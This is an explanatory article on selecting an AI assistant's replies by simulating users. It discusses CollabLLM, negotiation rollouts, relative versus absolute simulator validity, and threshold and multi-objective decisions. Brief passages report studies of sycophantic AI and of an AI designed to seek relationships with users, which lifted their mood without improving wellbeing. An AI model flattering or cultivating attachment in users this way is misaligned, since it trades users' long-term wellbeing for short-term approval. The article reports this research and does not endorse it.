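# Choosing assistant responses with simulated users: when a correct ranking is enough and when outcome estimates must be accurate

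## How a response can be chosen by simulating what the user does next

An AI assistant based on a large language model can usually answer a message in several reasonable ways. If a user wants help with a cover letter, the assistant might write a full draft at once or first ask a question about the job. Which reply is better depends largely on what happens next. The draft may save time, or it may lead to five rounds of corrections that one question would have prevented. The assistant, or the process that trains it, can try to predict this by simulating the user. A second language model plays the user, the conversation continues for a few turns after each possible reply, and the system picks the reply whose simulated conversations turn out best.

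The model that plays the user is called a *user simulator*. *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes its basic task as generating a participant's next utterance from the conversation so far and the participant's context, such as demographics or knowledge of the subject. A simulator can be an ordinary chat model with a prompt that describes the user, or a model trained further on users' messages. Its replies vary from one run to the next, so a single simulated conversation is weak evidence about the assistant's response.

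### The selection procedure

The procedure is older than today's assistants. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal*, built it into a negotiating agent. Two parties had to divide a handful of books, hats and balls. Each party had its own private values for the items, worth ten points in total, and a failed negotiation earned both sides nothing. Before sending a message, the agent went through these steps:

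1. It took the conversation so far as its starting point.
2. It generated ten *candidate responses*, meaning ten complete messages that it could send next.
3. For each candidate it simulated the rest of the negotiation five times, writing both parties' messages. One such simulated continuation is a *rollout*.
4. It scored each rollout by its *outcome*, here the points that the agent would take away from the deal.
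5. It averaged the five scores for each candidate.
6. It sent the candidate with the highest average.

In symbols, if $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_N$ are the rollouts that follow candidate $a$, and $R$ is the score of a rollout, then the predicted value of the candidate is

$$\hat V(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(\tau_i)$$

and the system picks the candidate with the largest $\hat V(a)$.

Lewis and colleagues illustrate the benefit of rollouts with the choice between accepting an offer and making a counter-offer. A model that imitates human negotiators will often give acceptance the higher probability because there are fewer ways to word it. The counter-offer may still lead to a better deal, and rollouts can reveal this.

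Suppose the simulated user gives ratings of 6, 7 and 5 out of 10 in three rollouts after the full cover letter, an average of 6. In three rollouts after the question about the job, the ratings are 8, 4 and 9, an average of 7. The system asks the question because its average is higher, even though one of its rollouts had the lowest rating of all six.

### CollabLLM

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to an assistant that helps with documents, code and mathematics. It is meant to fix a weakness in the usual training methods, which reward each reply by itself and so give an assistant little incentive to ask a clarifying question, since asking one doesn't complete the task immediately.

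CollabLLM instead scores a reply by the conversation that follows it. Wu and colleagues call this score the multiturn-aware reward. For a reply $m$, after a conversation history $h$ with a user whose goal is $g$, it is the expected score of the whole conversation over its possible continuations $f$:

$$\mathrm{MR}(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\left[R^*(h, m, f \mid g)\right]$$

The conversation score $R^*$ has one part for success and one for the user's experience. The success part measures how well the final product matches a reference, using similarity to a target article, the pass rate of the code, or the correctness of a mathematical answer. The experience part subtracts a length penalty of at most 1 and adds another language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of qualities such as engagement.

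The simulated user is GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. For document tasks, its prompt contains a finished article that would satisfy the user, along with instructions to stay vague early on, make occasional mistakes and end the chat once the goal is met. To limit computation, each reply gets three rollouts of at most two further turns. Wu and colleagues tried windows of one, two and three turns. Longer windows generally gave better results but took more computation, so the team chose two as a compromise.

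In one example, the choice between two responses depended on the scoring rule. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words with NLTK, a Python library for language processing. Response A provides code immediately, but the code also converts everything to lower case and removes common words, which the user didn't request. Response B first asks about the details. A language-model judge that rated only the helpfulness of the reply itself scored A higher. A pure task-success score gave both replies zero, since A's code was wrong and B contained no solution yet. The multiturn-aware reward scored B much higher because the simulated user's answers led to correct code within two or three turns.

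In CollabLLM, all this happens during training. The higher-scoring reply at each turn becomes the "chosen" one and a lower-scoring reply the "rejected" one. Direct preference optimization, which trains on such pairs, then shifts the assistant towards the chosen replies. Once the pair exists, the method uses only the order of the two scores, and the gap between them can be modest. In the document-editing data, chosen replies averaged 0.312 and rejected replies 0.246, with standard deviations above 0.1 in both groups. Wu and colleagues also trained a variant with a reinforcement-learning method that uses the score itself as the reward. In related work, *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains assistants by reinforcement learning over whole simulated conversations, and *RLHS* (2025) collects feedback only after simulating a consequence.

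Wu and colleagues then tested the finished assistant with 201 workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker wrote a document with CollabLLM or one of two comparison models. CollabLLM raised user satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. These results are evidence about the assistant as a whole, but they can't show how often the simulator had ranked individual replies correctly, because each participant talked to one assistant and saw only one reply at each point.

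### What counts as an outcome, and what it costs to observe one

The procedure picks the best response according to whatever outcomes its designer chose to score. Some outcomes are visible when the chat ends, such as whether the code runs or what rating the user leaves. Others come later, such as whether the user acted on a piece of advice and how they felt some weeks afterwards. Early and late outcomes can differ. In a month-long experiment, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that an AI designed to seek a relationship with its users temporarily lifted their mood but did not improve their long-term wellbeing. A simulator could therefore predict users' immediate mood perfectly without predicting their long-term wellbeing.

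Even the quick outcomes are expensive to collect from people. Wu and colleagues paid $10 per conversation in their user study, and conversations averaged 28.4 minutes. Their document-editing training data covers 2,303 turns. Collecting three human continuations for each of two replies at every turn would take 13,818 conversations, or roughly $138,000 at that price. Two-turn continuations would cost less than full conversations, but this is only one of three training sets, and the cost would recur whenever the assistant changed.

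A simulator can restart from exactly the same point as often as needed, so it can test both responses on the same user in the same state. A real person who has answered the question in response B has now thought about the details, and may react to response A differently than if they had seen it first. A study with real people therefore has to show the two responses to different people, or to the same person in different states, and average over many of them.

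Measuring later outcomes takes long studies as well as large ones. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK, in which 75% of those who had a 20-minute discussion with GPT-4o reported following its advice. The researchers asked participants about their wellbeing right after the chat and again two weeks later, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) assigned 1,400 American adults to four conditions, three of which involved twelve sessions with an AI over three weeks. Over longer periods, people drop out. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for conversations with AI characters, and 439 of them (37.1%) completed the follow-up about a year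 later. The analysis then needed a statistical correction because people who come back may differ from those who do not.

Each of these studies compares a few conditions or patterns of use, whereas building CollabLLM's training data required comparing replies at more than 7,000 turns.

### Absolute and relative validity

Simulated outcomes therefore replace real ones that nobody could collect on that scale, which raises the question of how accurate they must be. Researchers who study drivers faced the same problem decades ago. A driving simulator lets them test a new tunnel design or the effects of alcohol without putting anyone in danger, but people may drive differently when they know they cannot crash. *Driving Simulator Validation Studies* (Blana, 1996) describes the two standards the field adopted. A simulator has *relative validity* when differences in performance have the same order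 and direction in the simulator as on the road. It has *absolute validity* when the numerical values are also about equal.

Blana's wording applies the absolute standard to the size of the differences, while a stricter reading applies it to the measurements themselves. If everybody drives exactly 10 km/h too fast in a simulator, the differences in speed are all correct even though every speed is wrong. Knapper, Christoph and colleagues (2015) used the stricter reading in *Comparing a driving simulator to the real road regarding distracted driving speed*. Their 16 participants drove the same route twice in a simulator and twice on real roads, with distractions that included phone conversations. Speeds in the two settings were not equivalent, which ruled out absolute validity, but the distractions changed speed in the same direction in both, which supported relative validity.

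The best-known early test is Blaauw's *Driving Experience and Task Demands in Simulator and Instrumented Car* (1982). He studied a fixed-base simulator, whose cabin does not move, at the Institute for Perception of the Dutch research organisation TNO. Experienced and inexperienced drivers drove a straight road in the simulator and in a real car fitted with measuring instruments, under instructions that demanded more or less accuracy. Blaauw looked separately at longitudinal control (essentially handling speed) and lateral control (keeping the car in position across the lane).

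Blaauw found good absolute and relative validity for longitudinal control, but only good relative validity for lateral control. Blana reports that experienced drivers held a steadier line than beginners, but that drivers' lateral position varied more in the simulator than in the car. Blaauw's explanation was that drivers on the road feel the car slide sideways, while a stationary cabin gives no such sensation, so drivers in the simulator were slower to perceive small drifts. They had no trouble perceiving rotation. Performance also differed more between experienced drivers and beginners in the simulator than on the road, so a simulator can exaggerate a difference and still show its direction correctly.

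In an earlier experiment, described in *De voertuigsimulator van IZF TNO*, Blaauw, van der Horst and Godthelp had found that lateral control in the TNO simulator lacked even this relative validity, and they recommended bringing the simulator's dynamics closer to the car's. *Driving experience and task demands in simulator and instrumented car*, the progress report on the next experiment, describes that change and gives the same pattern of results as the 1982 article. Blaauw's explanation for the remaining mismatch is open to doubt. When other researchers repeated the experiment in 1995 on a newer TNO simulator with computer-generated images, lane keeping no longer differed from the real road, and Blana suggests that the scale model used in the old simulator may have caused the earlier difference.

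Later work gives no reason to assume either kind of validity in advance. *Driving simulator validity*, a survey by TNO, reports that mid-level simulators generally reach absolute validity for route choice and relative validity for speed and lateral control, so validity must be judged separately for each measure. *Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies* covers 44 comparisons with real driving. The simulator achieved absolute or relative validity in about half of them, and its results were not valid in a third. More realistic simulators were not consistently more valid.

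The two standards also apply to simulated users. Let $V(a)$ be the real average outcome of candidate $a$, and let $\hat V(a)$ be the simulator's estimate of it. Absolute validity means that $\hat V(a)$ is close to $V(a)$ for each candidate. Relative validity means that $\hat V(a) > \hat V(b)$ whenever $V(a) > V(b)$. In the constructed cover-letter example, the simulator predicted 6 for the draft and 7 for the question. If the real averages were 3 and 4, the question would still be the right choice, even though both predictions were too high by 3. If the real averages were 6.6 and 6.4, each prediction would be off by only 0.6, but the draft would be the better choice.

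In the negotiation experiment by Lewis and colleagues, scores with a simulated partner differed considerably from scores with people, and they ranked one pair of agents correctly and another incorrectly. The results are for whole agents, not single messages. With the simulated partner, a model trained to imitate people, a plain agent averaged 5.4 points and an agent with rollouts averaged 7.3. With people, the averages were 4.7 and 5.2, a much smaller gain in the same direction. A third agent, which had practised against the simulated partner, scored 7.1 with it but only 4.3 with people, slightly below the plain agent.

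A simulator can rank candidate responses correctly even if the outcomes it predicts for them are wrong. Positions differ on whether those errors matter. One is that choosing a response requires only a correct ranking. Another is that some decisions also require accurate outcome estimates. A third is that neither a correct ranking nor accurate estimates can replace testing the chosen response on real people.

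## The case that the right order is enough

A system that picks the candidate with the highest predicted outcome uses the predictions only to make that choice. Errors in the predictions do harm only when they change which candidate ranks first, and many errors don't. He and Song make the same point in *Introductory Tutorial*, a guide to choosing designs by simulation.

### Which errors cancel

Take one conversation and the candidate responses available at that point. The simulator's score for candidate $a$ has four parts:

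$$\hat V(a) = V(a) + c + b(a) + \varepsilon(a)$$

Here $V(a)$ is the real average outcome. The *shared bias* $c$ is an error that is the same for every candidate in the conversation, such as when a simulated user is two points too generous whatever the assistant writes. The *response-specific bias* $b(a)$ differs between candidates, such as when the simulated user gives extra credit for long replies. The noise $\varepsilon(a)$ comes from running a limited number of rollouts. It averages zero, and running more rollouts reduces it but doesn't reduce either bias.

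Subtracting B's score from A's removes $c$:

$$\hat V(A) - \hat V(B) = [V(A) - V(B)] + [b(A) - b(B)] + [\varepsilon(A) - \varepsilon(B)]$$

Suppose that A is really the better reply and that there are enough rollouts to make the noise negligible. The simulator then ranks A first exactly when

$$V(A) - V(B) > b(B) - b(A)$$

The left side is the true gap, and the right side is the advantage that response-specific bias gives B. If the bias favours A, the right side is negative and the condition holds automatically.

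In a hypothetical example, response A leads to a solved task for 50% of users and response B for 44%. One simulator overestimates both success rates by 30 percentage points. Another is off by only 4 points on each rate, but in opposite directions.

| Constructed example | Real success rate | Simulator that adds 0.30 | Simulator off by 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Response B | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
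| Chosen response | | A | B |
| Regret | | 0 | 0.06 |

*Regret* is the real outcome of the best candidate minus the real outcome of the chosen one. The much more accurate simulator has the higher regret because its two errors favour B by a total of 0.08, which is more than the true gap of 0.06.

If both errors had been smaller than 0.03, half the gap, they could not have reversed the order, whatever their direction. So accurate enough values guarantee a correct order. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves a related result for reward models, which score an assistant's responses during training. Reducing the squared error of individual scores also lowers an upper limit on the error in ordering pairs. But accuracy isn't necessary, since the simulator that adds 0.30 also gets the order right.

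The inequality also limits the regret from a wrong choice. Leaving noise aside, the system picks B over the better response A only if the bias in B's favour is at least as large as the true gap, so the regret can't exceed that bias. With more than two candidates, the best one has to rank first, but the order of the rest doesn't affect the choice.

A shared bias can vary between conversations and still cancel, as long as the system only compares replies within one conversation. For example, a simulated user could be too generous in conversations about poetry and too harsh in conversations about tax. The bias would not cancel if the system had to check a reply against a fixed minimum standard. A simulator can also shrink or exaggerate every difference between replies by the same positive factor without changing their order. Blaauw's driving simulator similarly exaggerated the difference between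 beginners and experienced drivers.

The cancellation can fail at the ends of a scale. Suppose every real user would give reply A 8 out of 10 and reply B 7, and the simulated users add three points to every rating, up to the maximum of 10. Both replies then get a 10, and the simulated ratings no longer place A above B.

Operations researchers use the same decomposition. In *Input-Output Uncertainty Comparisons for Discrete Optimization via Simulation*, Song and Nelson write a simulated result as real performance plus bias plus noise. They note that a decision-maker who knew the bias was the same for every option could safely ignore it. To show what happens when the bias differs, they compare four policies that restock a warehouse to different levels. Real demand averages 26 units a day, but the simulation has to use an estimate. If the estimate is 25 or 27, the simulated costs are wrong,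 but the policy that is actually cheapest still ranks first. If it is 24 or 28, a different policy ranks first. One of the four is never the cheapest at any of these demand levels, so a manager could rule it out without knowing the true demand.

More simulation would not help the manager whose estimate is 24. He and Song stress that errors in a simulation's inputs carry through to its results even with unlimited runs. The corresponding error in a user simulator would be to simulate a user who is too patient or knows too much, and thousands of extra rollouts with the same simulated user would not correct it.

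*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) derives a similar condition for reward models trained on human comparisons. Raters who don't attend to everything in a response may fall back on defaults, such as a preference for familiar formats or concise answers. The trained model then ranks two responses in the wrong order whenever the difference in how well they fit these defaults outweighs the difference in the qualities the raters did attend to.

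### Level errors and errors in differences

How much this helps in practice depends on whether real user simulators make mostly the same errors for every candidate response. Their absolute estimates are certainly unreliable. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), replacing one simulator with another changed the same assistant's success rate by nearly 9 percentage points, and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that simulated users gave uniformly more positive feedback than people. Such errors would not affect the choice of response if they were equally large for every candidate, but feedback that is too positive on average does not show whether they are.

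*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) separated the two kinds of error. Huang selected conversations from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, in which the assistant had either challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated. Huang then compared the user's actual next message with simulated ones. Among users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. A simulator based on gpt-6-luna pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. Its average rate was about 13 points too high, but the more serious problem for ranking is that it showed no difference between the two cases.

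In a smaller set of 194 conversations, Claude Sonnet 5.5 pushed back after 50.0% of challenges and 33.0% of endorsements, while the real users pushed back after 21.4% and 9.4%. Its average rate was 26 points too high, twice Luna's error, but its gap between challenges and endorsements was 17 points, reasonably close to the real users' 12. Choosing between these two simulators by average rate would therefore have selected the worse one for predicting the effect of a challenge. Huang treats the Sonnet result as exploratory. The challenges and endorsements also came from different conversations, so the experiment did not test two replies to the same message.

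*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) reports a similar separation in simulated social science experiments. Realism there means that simulated answers are associated with one another in the way real answers are, whereas a treatment effect is a change caused by an intervention. The two were only weakly related, and improving realism could even make the effect estimates worse. This supports judging a simulator by the differences it estimates between responses. It also means that sounding convincingly human is not a reason to trust a simulator's rankings.

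### Order takes fewer rollouts than value

One reason to rely on order is that ranking two responses correctly can take far fewer rollouts than estimating their average ratings precisely. Even with a perfect simulator, ratings vary between rollouts. In a constructed example, each response's ratings have a standard deviation of 2, and response A's average is 1 point above response B's. Estimating A's average to within 0.1 points with 95% confidence takes about 1,540 rollouts, while putting A above B with 95% probability takes about 22 rollouts of each.

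Extra rollouts also reduce wrong choices more than they reduce error in the estimates. Going from 22 rollouts to 88 halves the margin of error on each average, from 0.84 to 0.42 points, but cuts the chance of a wrong choice from about 5% to about 0.05%.

*Ordinal optimisation* builds on this difference. Ho and colleagues proposed it in 1992 for systems such as factories and communication networks, where evaluating one design accurately can require many long simulations. The engineer runs short, noisy simulations and looks only at which designs come out ahead. Under suitable conditions, the probability of choosing the wrong design falls exponentially with the number of runs, while the error in an estimated average falls only with the square root. Broadie, Han and Zeevi credit the exponential result to Dai's work of 1996. The conditions can fail if extreme results occur too often. Ratings with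 a fixed minimum and maximum avoid that problem, but two candidates with identical averages still have no correct order.

Ranking no longer saves rollouts when the candidates are nearly equal. If A were only 0.1 points better in the constructed example, ranking the pair correctly with 95% probability would take about 2,160 rollouts of each reply, more than it takes to estimate each average to within 0.1. But choosing the wrong reply would lower the average outcome by only 0.1 points, and the designer may reasonably accept that.

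Lau and Ho (1997), in *Universal Alignment Probabilities and Subset Selection for Ordinal Optimization*, made that attitude part of the method and called it goal softening. The engineer accepts any design in, say, the top 5% rather than insisting on the single best one. They point out that the design that looks best in a noisy simulation is often unlikely to be the true best. But the chance that at least one of the 50 best-looking designs is in the true top 50 can be close to one.

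That last figure is less impressive than it sounds, because 50 designs picked blindly from Lau and Ho's samples of 1,000 would include at least one of the true top 50 about 93% of the time. An engineer can also study a shortlist further, while an assistant has to send one reply, as the negotiating agent of Lewis and colleagues did when it chose from ten candidate messages. It still makes sense for an assistant to accept a good reply instead of the best one, but "good" has to refer to outcomes. Lau and Ho define their top 5% by rank, and the second-best of ten replies might be almost as good as the best or much worse.

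### Testing candidates on the same simulated users

Much of the noise in a comparison comes from differences between users. A demanding user may rate both replies low, while an easy-going user may rate both high. If more of the easy-going users happen to see reply A, it looks better than it is.

Paired rollouts avoid this. The system draws one simulated user, with a particular goal, level of knowledge and temperament, and continues the conversation after response A. It then returns to the same point and does the same after response B, with the same user. It records the difference between the two scores, repeats this with other users, and averages the differences.

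If the scores have standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ and a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the difference for one pair of rollouts is

$$\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

With both standard deviations at 2, independent rollouts give a variance of $4 + 4 = 8$. If pairing produces a correlation of 0.75, the variance falls to $8 - 6 = 2$. In the constructed example with a one-point gap, 6 pairs of rollouts are then enough, down from 22. The improvement matters most when there are few rollouts. With three per reply, as in CollabLLM, the chance of ordering this pair correctly rises from about 73% to about 89%.

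Dai and Chen (1996), in *The effect of correlation on ordinal comparison of discrete event dynamic systems*, found that the correlation between designs strongly affects how quickly their order becomes clear. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) applies the idea to language models, which choose their words partly at random. When the models shared the same source of randomness, reaching the same conclusions took up to 75% fewer samples. The study compared whole models on benchmarks, so the reduction may differ for single replies.

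Testing both replies on the same users can also make the difference between their scores noisier. Suppose impatient users love the immediate draft and hate the question, while careful users feel the reverse. The two scores are then negatively correlated. At a correlation of −0.25, the variance of the difference in the constructed example is 10 with pairing and 8 with independent rollouts. *On the Effectiveness of Common Random Numbers* reports experiments with a typical inventory model in which reusing the same random inputs also increased the variance. A designer who notices the problem can go back to independent rollouts.

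The coupled-generation study found that when researchers rank more than two models by their win rates in pairwise comparisons, shared and independent randomness can lead to different rankings, even with unlimited samples. Averaging the paired differences is safer than counting wins, because the way results are paired affects how often one model beats another but not the difference between their averages.

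Pairing does not reduce response-specific bias. It gives a more precise estimate of the difference that the simulator predicts, including any part of that difference that is wrong. With the simulator that scores A at 0.46 and B at 0.48, better pairing would make the system choose B more reliably.

### Choosing a treatment and estimating its effect

Research on business decisions has arrived at the same position from another direction. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, consider firms that use models to decide which customers should get an offer or an advertisement. The effect on a customer with characteristics $x$ is the expected difference between the outcome with the offer, $Y(1)$, and the outcome without it, $Y(0)$:

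$$\tau(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X = x]$$

If any positive effect makes the offer worthwhile, the firm needs to know only whether $\tau(x)$ is above zero. If the offer has a cost, the firm might need to know whether the effect exceeds 1%. Overestimating the effect for a customer whose true effect is above that threshold does not change the firm's decision.

Fernández-Loría and Provost illustrate this with two models that estimate an offer's effect on the same customer, whom the offer helps. One model's estimate is far from the true effect but still positive, while the other's is closer but negative, so the more accurate model leads to the wrong decision. Fernández-Loría and Provost therefore recommend judging such models by regret and, where possible, training them to assign treatments correctly rather than to estimate effects.

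A cheap but biased simulator can therefore guide a decision better than a small study with real people. In a constructed example with the earlier success rates of 0.50 and 0.44, suppose 50 real people try response A and another 50 try response B. The study is unbiased, but the sample is so small that A comes out ahead only about seven times in ten. Suppose also that a simulator has a response-specific bias that halves A's lead to 0.03. With 5,000 rollouts per response, it still puts A ahead more than 99% of the time.

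If the bias favoured B by 0.07 instead of 0.03, the simulator would choose correctly only about 16% of the time, and further rollouts would bring that figure closer to zero. Fernández-Loría and Provost also describe how bias can ruin a decision, make little difference to it, or even improve it by pushing the estimate further towards the correct side.

Their evidence that the distinction matters outside constructed cases includes work on Spotify playlists that aimed to increase listening time. Models trained to choose the right treatment outperformed models trained to estimate effects, even with more than half a billion observations to learn from. They also analysed data on nearly 14 million users from the advertising platform Criteo, which had shown an advertisement to a random 85% of them. One model estimated how much the advertisement increased each user's chance of a conversion, such as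 a purchase. The other predicted only who would convert without the advertisement, and was trained only on users who had not seen it. Targeting the users who scored highest on the second model produced at least as many conversions as targeting with the first, for any given cost.

A model can therefore support good choices without estimating the relevant effect. Fernández-Loría and Provost explain that this can happen when the people most likely to buy anyway are also the people most influenced by advertising. That correlation might not hold for other customers. Fernández-Loría and Provost could confirm that the shortcut worked in this case because Criteo had assigned the advertisement at random.

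### When an increasing distortion is harmless

On a stronger version of the claim that order is enough, a simulator may distort outcomes in any way that preserves their order. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, defend a version of this for reward models, arguing that a model used to pick good responses needs to learn the true reward only up to a monotonic transformation, meaning a rescaling that preserves order. One of their alternatives to the standard method, an ordinary classifier trained to predict which responses people prefer, performed well in comparisons covering more than 12,000 experimental runs.

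Their argument assumes that each response to a given prompt has a single fixed value $V$. If the simulator distorts these values by a strictly increasing function $f$, then $V(A) > V(B)$ implies $f(V(A)) > f(V(B))$, and the choice is the same. But the system averages many simulated outcomes for each response, one per rollout. The choice is still the same if $f$ distorts the averages, though it can change if $f$ distorts each outcome before averaging.

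In a constructed case, every user would rate response A 6 out of 10. Half of the users would rate response B 9 and the other half 2, for an average of 5.5, so A is better on average. Now suppose the simulator reports $y^2/10$ whenever the real rating would be $y$. The ratings of 2, 6 and 9 become 0.4, 3.6 and 8.1, which are still in the right order. A's average is now 3.6, while B's is

$$\frac{8.1 + 0.4}{2} = 4.25$$

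The system picks B, although the simulator has ordered every single outcome correctly.

Squaring stretches the top of the scale, which favors a response with a few enthusiastic users. A distortion that compresses the top puts such a response at a disadvantage. Suppose every user would rate A 4, while half would rate B 9 and half would rate it 0. B has the higher average, 4.5, but if a simulator output the square root of each rating, A would average 2 and B would average 1.5.

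In the earlier decomposition, such distortions are response-specific bias. Squaring lowers A's average by 2.4 points and B's by 1.25. The difference of 1.15 points favors B and is enough to reverse a true lead of 0.5 for A.

If the only possible outcomes are success and failure, any increasing distortion just assigns them two new values, so the response with the higher success rate keeps the higher average. This makes task success safer to compare than ratings or wellbeing. For any outcome, stretching the whole scale evenly is also harmless. And no increasing distortion can reverse the order if, for every score, at least as many users reach that score or higher with A as with B. In the case with ratings of 6, 9 and 2, half of the users give B a 9 and nobody gives A a 9, so neither response has this advantage over the other.

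Economists have the same problem with happiness surveys. People answer in ordered categories such as "very happy" and "not too happy", and researchers compare the average happiness of two groups. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, show that such answers can establish which group is happier on average only under strong conditions, and that transforming the happiness scale while preserving its order can reverse findings from standard methods. They checked nine prominent areas of happiness research, and the data did not meet the conditions in any of them.

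Their objection applies to the real ratings as well as the simulated ones. A's higher average, 6 against B's 5.5, makes it the better response only if a drop from 6 to 2 matters more to users than a rise from 6 to 9. If the benefit to users grew with the square of the rating, B would be the better response, and the simulator's supposedly distorted scores would have ranked the two correctly.

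## The case that outcome levels matter too

The argument that a correct ranking is enough depends on the assumptions that the assistant will send one of the candidates and that a single number captures how well each one turns out. Fernández-Loría and Provost, who argue that the ranking of the alternatives is what matters, note that most research in this area considers decisions where the options are distinct and one choice does not affect another. An assistant may also have to decide whether to answer at all, or which users should get help that is in short supply. A correct ranking of the replies in each conversation may not be enough to make these decisions.

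### Whether any response is good enough

Suppose a designer wants the assistant to refer a user with a tax problem to a human adviser unless its best reply has at least a 70% chance of solving the problem. In the earlier constructed example, the simulator that adds 30 percentage points to every response's success rate correctly ranks response A first. But this shared bias does not cancel when A's estimated success rate is compared with a fixed threshold. The simulator puts that rate at 80% when it is really 50%, so the assistant sends A when it should have referred the user.

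The right height for the bar depends on the cost of mistakes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes a scoring rule for tests in which a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If the chance of being right is $p$, the expected score from answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. With a penalty of 9 points, the bar is 0.9. An assistant that puts its chance at 0.99 when it is really 0.95 still makes the right choice. One that puts its chance at 0.92 when it is really 0.88 makes the wrong choice, although its error is the same size.

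If a biased simulator still ranks responses correctly, a designer can in principle correct for the bias by changing the cut-off on its scores. Fernández-Loría and Loría (2022) prove in *Causal Scoring* that if scores rank individuals correctly by the effect of a treatment, then for any cut-off on the real effects there is a cut-off on the scores that selects the same people. A firm that can treat only 1,000 customers takes the 1,000 highest scores. But if the cut-off is a fixed effect size, they concede that the matching score "may not be immediately clear". The designer would need some real outcomes to find it.

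The result also requires the simulator to rank all cases correctly in a single order. If a simulator scores responses about poetry too high and responses about tax too low, no single cut-off will work for both subjects.

In the Criteo advertising data, predicted conversions were a good guide to whom to target, even though conversion rates were much higher than the advertisement's average effect. Fernández-Loría and Loría report that about 0.3% of users converted, and that the advertisement raised that rate by about 0.1 percentage points on average. If a firm needed an effect of 0.2 points to cover the cost of an advertisement and mistook conversion rates for effects, it would advertise to the average user at a loss.

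Choosing from more candidates also makes it easier for a bad reply to be accepted. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, trained a reward model on choices that included rejecting every reply, so that a positive score meant "acceptable". With one candidate per prompt, the model wrongly accepted 104 replies. When it picked the best of 32, it wrongly accepted 210, even though average quality rose. The highest of 32 imperfect scores is likely to be an overestimate.

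Rho and Lee therefore raised the acceptance threshold as the number of candidates grew, and let the system abstain if no candidate passed. In a version that generated two batches of 16 candidates, wrong acceptances fell to 63, and average quality dropped only from 0.486 to 0.466 on a scale from −1 to 1. The test was small and artificial, with a 270-million-parameter model continuing film reviews and a sentiment classifier replacing human judges. But the same problem can occur with simulated users, because picking the top score favours replies whose scores are too high.

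### Whether to ask a question first

CollabLLM treats a clarifying question as one more candidate, and order is then enough as long as the simulated outcome includes everything the question costs the user. Other methods count that cost separately. In *Value of Information* (2026), the assistant starts with a belief $b$ about what the user might want, and $V(b)$ is the expected outcome of the best action under that belief. A question $q$ may get various answers $y$, each of which would change the belief to $b_{q,y}$. The question's net value is

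$$\mathrm{NetVoI}(q) = \mathbb{E}_y\left[V(b_{q,y})\right] - V(b) - c$$

where $c$ is the cost of asking. The assistant asks the question with the highest net value, or acts immediately if no question has a positive one.

In a constructed example, asking the user a question would raise the expected rating from 6.0 to 6.4 but impose a burden equivalent to 0.5 points, so the assistant shouldn't ask. If a simulator overestimates both ratings by two points, it still predicts a gain of 0.4, and the assistant correctly skips the question. But if it doubles the gap between the ratings, it predicts a gain of 0.8, and the assistant asks when it shouldn't.

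*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that a question has no positive information value if the answer would not change what the assistant believes, what it may do or what it would gain by acting. The question may still affect the user directly, for instance by seeming polite. A simulated user who enjoys being consulted could therefore make a useless question look worthwhile.

There is some evidence that estimating the gain from a question works in practice. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, tested the approach on ambiguous questions and household tasks. On the household tasks, it improved preference satisfaction by 13–15% over a model trained to ask for clarification, while asking a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models asked for less clarification when given more reasoning effort.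 These results are for whole assistants, so they do not show how accurately the method estimated the gain from any one question.

### Weighing several outcomes

A simulator can rank two replies correctly on every outcome, and the system can still choose the wrong reply when it adds the outcomes together. The following hypothetical example weights satisfaction and wellbeing equally.

| Constructed example | Satisfaction | Wellbeing | Total |
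|---|---|---|---|
| Response A, real | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Response B, real | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| Response A, simulated | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Response B, simulated | 9 | 5 | 14 |

The simulator correctly predicts that users find B more satisfying and that A is better for their wellbeing. But it doubles the gap in satisfaction from 2 points to 4, which outweighs the 3-point gap in wellbeing. If it had estimated satisfaction at 3 for A and 5 for B, both three points too low, A would still have won by 11 to 10. Ranking the replies on each outcome is enough to choose between them only when one is at least as good as the other on every outcome.

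Putting the outcomes on a common scale before adding them does not solve the problem. *GDPO* (2026), a training method for several rewards, normalises each reward separately within a group of replies and then applies the designer's weights. With only the two replies above, each outcome would become +1 for the reply that does better on it and −1 for the other. Both replies would total zero, and A's real advantage would disappear. *GDPO* also reports that changing the weights doesn't always produce the intended priorities when one objective is much harder than another. As a remedy, it discusses giving credit for the easier objective only if the model also does well on the harder one.

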